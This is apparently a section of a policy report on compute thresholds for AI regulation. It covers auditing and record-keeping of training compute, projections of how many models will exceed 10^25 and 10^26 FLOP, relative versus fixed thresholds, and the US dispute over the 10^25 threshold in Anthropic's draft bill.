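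Regulators can also demand records. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request documents and information from providers. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over its models' security incidents, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports, and the state has since sued the company. Subpoenas help only if the developer has kept the records. LaRoche criticizes the state laws for requiring incident reports without specifying what evidence a developer must keep. The same gap affects compute, since SB 53 does not require developers to preserve their training logs, whereas EU providers must document how they estimated compute.

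Cloud companies hold a second set of records in their billing systems, which already log the type of chip, the hours used and the power drawn. Ansari rates this as the most immediately usable source. Chip-hours alone can be enough to show that a model is below a threshold. An H100 running at its peak BF16 speed needs 28 million hours to do 10^26 FLOP, or 14 million in FP8, so any run that used fewer than 14 million H100-hours is certainly below California's line. Showing that a run is above the line is harder because billing records don't include utilisation. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 70 million hours at 40% of the BF16 peak, but 140 million at 20%.

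Each provider's billing records also cover only its own services. They leave out a developer's own data centres, and a company that rents from Amazon, Google and others could split its work so that no single provider has a record of all of it. Ansari describes one proposal in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

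Other methods are less mature. Researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users trying to hide their training. Power meters can reveal a large cluster but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. H100s already contain counters for the operations they perform, but the chip's firmware can access them, and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely.

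The audited compute breakdown that Dean and Larsen propose would go further, because the developer would log every workload it runs. Each entry would give the chip type, chip-hours, time and who ran it, and entries for research jobs would also list the code, data and any further jobs they started. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the breakdown in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. That would give the figures some legal force, because the law forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. They would prefer to move the figures to a channel with real liability, such as financial filings.

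They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic version, and that extra auditing measures would limit the error to about 6%. That figure is a projection, and nobody has yet audited a leading company this way. They especially worry about compute that a company uses outside the logged systems and research that it labels as something else. Auditors may also be reluctant to challenge the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

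Dean and Larsen designed their system to verify a slowdown in AI development, and even 6% may be too loose for a legal threshold. If the 6% is a share of everything a company runs, it amounts to about 104,000 of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Over 90 days at 40% of their BF16 peak, those chips would do 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times California's threshold. At a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 6% of the chips would do 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP under the same assumptions, which is above the EU's threshold.

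To test a single model against a threshold, an auditor would need to add up the chip-hours logged for it, from pretraining through reinforcement learning. Converting those hours to FLOP would require the measured utilisation, which the proposed log does not include. The auditor could check the result against an estimate based on the number of active parameters and training tokens, and a developer that kept both records could probably be held to a tighter standard than 30%.

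By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. The law requires it to consider whether developers can determine in advance that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can predict fairly well whether a model will exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations, but outsiders would struggle to verify it without audited logs.

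## Setting a threshold and predicting how many models it will cover

A legislator who chooses a compute threshold is also predicting how many models it will cover. California faces that choice again as it reviews SB 53's definitions, and members of Congress face it as they draft a federal law. The prediction depends on the size of the largest training run, how fast that size is growing, and how many models developers train at each smaller size.

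### From the largest run to a number of models

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published a projection of model counts, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, in April 2025. They looked at how developers had divided training compute between large and small models since 2017, and found that models of ten times the size had received about ten times as much compute in total. Since each of those models also takes ten times as much, every tenfold range of size contains about the same number of models. In their projections, developers release 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, about half as many within a factor of three, and half as many again within a factor of thirty. This gives a rule of thumb:

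new models a year above a threshold ≈ 15 × log₁₀(largest run / threshold)

The table applies it to three possible sizes for the largest run at the end of 2026. The first is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the last is the size the largest run would reach if it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4.

| Largest run (FLOP) | New models a year above 10^25 | New models a year above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
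| 5 × 10^26 | 25 | 10 |
| 10^27 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 40 | 25 |

Not knowing the size of the largest training run makes the count of covered models uncertain by a factor of 1.6 at the lower threshold and 2.5 at the higher one, because the higher one is closer to the frontier. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the number of new models above any fixed threshold rises by about ten each year. A regulator with enough staff for 30 new models in the first year would need enough for 60 three years later.

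### Two projections

Kumar and Manning first project the world's AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a forecast based on chip supply (3.4-fold) and the historical growth of training compute (6.3-fold). They assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. The largest run gets between 5% and 50% of the training compute. They divide the training compute among model size ranges and fill each range with models until its share runs out. They run this 1,000 times with different inputs to get their 90% intervals.

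Epoch AI's May 2025 projection starts from the largest run instead. It multiplies hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run, which makes the largest run's compute grow 4.6-fold a year. It then predicts that developers will release 18% more notable models each year, reaching 162 in 2030, and assumes that the compute of these models will be distributed below the largest run's as it has been since 2010.

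Both give running totals of models above 10^26 FLOP:

| End of year | Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 2029 | | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

Epoch AI's median forecast reaches 80 models one year before Kumar and Manning's. The two forecasts diverge in 2027, when Kumar and Manning assume that a smaller share of compute goes to training. Their projected training compute therefore grows only about threefold that year, while Epoch AI's projected largest training run still grows 4.6-fold.

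For the 10^25 threshold, Kumar and Manning project 77 models by the end of 2026 and 165 (interval 103 to 306) by the end of 2028. Not all of these would fall under the EU's AI Act. Some developers will release their models only in China, for example, and it is unclear whether the Act treats video generators as general-purpose models.

The ranges reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Kumar and Manning's intervals reflect uncertainty about their inputs, but not about gaps in the data. Epoch AI's outer figures come from two scenarios, one in which investment in the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion and one in which it reaches $1 trillion. The shape of the historical distribution adds further uncertainty, since replacing it with the pattern from an unusual year changes Epoch AI's counts by up to a factor of two.

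Both projections also count only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or expensive to train. This leaves out few models near the frontier but many far below it. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. By 2028, 10^25 FLOP will be about three orders of magnitude below the frontier, so the projected 165 models is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate.

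Kumar and Manning tested their model on 2020 to 2023, the same years they had fitted it to, and its 90% intervals contained all 24 historical counts they checked. But well-calibrated 90% intervals would miss about two of the 24. The medians were less accurate. In 2021, developers released 19 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, while Kumar and Manning's median estimate was 9.

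### Counting the models that exist

Epoch AI's most recent list of models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Kumar and Manning's median projections were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 in mid-2025 is almost exactly on track. However, the projection and the list both rely on Epoch AI's estimates. Kumar and Manning also assumed that the largest training run of 2024 was the same size as GPT-4o's, which Epoch AI had imputed from benchmark scores.

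The count of 33 is itself an estimate. Epoch AI grades its compute figures as high-precision for only nine of those models and gives no figure for eight. It also lists 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out being above it, so the true number in mid-2025 could have been as high as 55. It could also have been well under 33, because six of the models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. The next table shows what happens to the 25 models with figures if every estimate is double the true value.

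| Threshold (FLOP) | Models at or above it | If the true figures are half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 16 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 | 3 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 1 |

The list has two models above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, though Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on whether Claude Opus 4 exceeds that figure. Grok 4, which came out after the list ends, brings the known total to at most three. That is at or below the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11 for the end of 2025, and below Epoch AI's median of 10.

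Nobody has published a comparable list for late 2026, when the median projections are 24 and about 30 models. Anthropic's disclosure excludes most of the year's Claude models, though probably not the largest ones, and OpenAI has published no totals. Either the projections for 10^26 were too high or developers have trained a dozen or more such models without saying so, and public evidence can't show which. The European Commission could check the projections for 10^25, since providers have to notify it of each model above that threshold. It could publish the number of notifications without revealing any company's compute total.

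Any mismatch could come partly from what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it are one entry. Several versions of Claude Opus would also be one entry if they came from the same pretraining run, but a law might require a report for each release.

### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A legislator can keep the number of covered models from growing by defining the threshold relative to the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the largest existing run, and for the next three months the duties apply to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Because the threshold rises with the frontier, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The forecast intervals run from 6 or 7 models at the low end to between 25 and 35 at the high end. The actual count has varied more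 than the median forecasts, falling from 19 in 2021 to 11 in 2023.

The drawback of this stability is that every model's status depends on the estimate for the largest run. If the largest run is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and GPT-5 is above it on Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25. If another company has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26 and GPT-5 is below it. With a fixed threshold, a mistake about xAI's compute affects only xAI. By the rule of thumb, a regulator who overestimates the largest run threefold will cover about 8 new models a year instead of 15, and one who underestimates it threefold will cover about 22.

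The largest run is also the hardest to estimate. It probably belongs to a company that publishes nothing, and the model may be unreleased, like the three in Anthropic's charts. Developers would need to know the threshold before they start training, but because it is a tenth of the largest run's compute, announcing it would let them work out a rival's total. The regulator could hide the exact figure by rounding the threshold to the nearest factor of three.

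A relative threshold can also stop covering models that are no safer than before. If the largest run grows from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no longer covered, although an identical one was covered three months earlier. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the danger comes from what a model can do or from its being more advanced than any model people have had time to study.

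### What happens to a fixed threshold

As training compute grows, more models cross a fixed threshold each year. But algorithms also become more efficient, so developers need less compute to reach any given ability, and models with that ability start to appear below the threshold.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a developer needs 10^26 FLOP to train a model with some dangerous ability. Epoch AI gives 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year as the range of existing efficiency estimates, and the 2.7-fold rate from Ho and colleagues lies between them. After three years at 2.7-fold, the same ability takes

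10^26 / 2.7³ = 10^26 / 19.7 ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

A model with that ability would fall below both the Californian and EU thresholds. The last column adds a single ninefold gain from a new kind of reinforcement learning, which is about the gain estimated for the first reasoning models.

| Efficiency gain a year | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Years until it falls below 10^25 | After three years, with one ninefold gain (FLOP) |
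|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 2.7-fold | 5.1 × 10^24 | 2.3 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 | 7.5 × 10^22 |

The legislator would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 5 × 10^24 over the three years to keep covering this ability, but raise it to 1.25 × 10^28 to keep the number of covered models steady while the largest run grows fivefold a year. These figures differ by a factor of about 2,500, so no single threshold can achieve both aims.

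Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind's policy staff argues that regularly updating the threshold would be enough if only pretraining efficiency were changing. Reinforcement learning makes updating harder because nobody can measure well how much ability each FLOP of it adds, or how that depends on the pretrained model.

Some capability gains involve no training compute. The article's examples are Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which makes the underlying model far more useful by connecting it to files and other software, and OpenAI's o3, which scores much better when it can use tools. A company could give an old model new tools without changing the model's compute total.

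Despite these problems, a compute threshold remains a reasonable way to find models more capable than any before them, because the most capable new models will probably still come from the largest training runs. It is much worse at finding the models that match them a year or two later using less compute.

### The dispute over 10^25 in the United States

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026)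 quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that companies circulate drafts to show what they are asking for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

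The draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, argued that this threshold is too low. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post in which he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises his argument that leading models are near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and that small developers would struggle more than large ones with the cost of complying. Anthropic replies that it wants 10^25 to apply to large developers, and that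 10^26 would miss many of its own models.

Sacks's figure of 10^27 is plausible for the largest run. It is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and a fifth of what the growth trend implies for the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models above 10^27 by then, with a range of zero to five. But Sacks's figure is a poor description of leading models in general. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold.

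The claim about small developers holds up better. At the prices estimated earlier, a dollar of final-run spending buys between 5 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 costs $10 million to $20 million. A well-funded startup can afford that, and Inflection and Mistral had reached 10^25 by early 2024. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the same run will cost $3 million to $6 million in 2029.

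"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, several of them Chinese. At the same number of models per developer, the 165 models that Kumar and Manning forecast by 2028 would come from about 60 developers worldwide, though the true number of models could be several times higher. The EU already uses this threshold, so American startups that sell their models in Europe are subject to it anyway.

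Anthropic's claim about its own models is probably right, but the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Nesov's estimate of 7 to 8 × 10^25 for the Opus 4 models doesn't independently confirm the claim, because Nesov revised the estimate to fit the disclosure. The gap in coverage is also narrower than it sounds. Under a law like SB 53, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if any one of its runs passed 10^26, and the duties would apply to that model. A 10^26 threshold would miss the company's other models, which customers may use more.

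A compromise threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cover the Opus 4 models by Nesov's revised estimate and, if the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, about 23 new models a year instead of 30. It would soon be outdated, since annual efficiency gains of 2.7-fold would let a developer match those models with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP within a year.

### Adding revenue or capability tests

Much of this dispute is about which companies should have duties, and a compute threshold is an awkward way to decide that. CSIS found that American bills often combine a high compute threshold with a test based on revenue or compute cost.

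Revenue is the easier test to apply, because companies already have to calculate it and auditors check it. SB 53 sets a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for its heavier duties, and the same test in a federal bill would exempt most of the startups Sacks is concerned about. But a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A new company with rich investors could spend $1 billion to $2 billion on a 10^27 FLOP training run before it had sold anything.

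A threshold based on compute cost would cover that company, but it depends on the same uncertain quantities as a FLOP count, plus prices. At current prices, a $100 million threshold corresponds to 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. As chips get cheaper, it would correspond to more FLOP even if the law stayed the same, so models with a given ability would fall below it sooner than they would fall below a fixed FLOP threshold.

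Capability tests measure what legislators care about, and can identify a strong model that took little compute to train. Epoch AI and its co-authors suggest combining compute with benchmarks and testing by experts. California has passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, according to the Governor of California. But a developer can't know a test's result until it has trained the model, and the result depends on the tools and time that the testers allow.

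The choice of measure also affects how companies train their models. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on successive limits based on pretraining loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan answers that a limit on loss would encourage companies to shift compute into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. A FLOP count at least includes the compute used for reinforcement learning.

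The tests work best in combination. A law could cover every developer above 10^26 FLOP, but only those with large revenues between 10^25 and 10^26. Capability tests could then decide which models need more than basic reporting. This would answer Sacks's objection about startups and Anthropic's about its own models. Errors in compute estimates would also matter less, because a large company's model would be covered whether it took 7 × 10^25 FLOP or 1.5 × 10^26, and a startup's total would matter only if it spent $100 million or more on a run.
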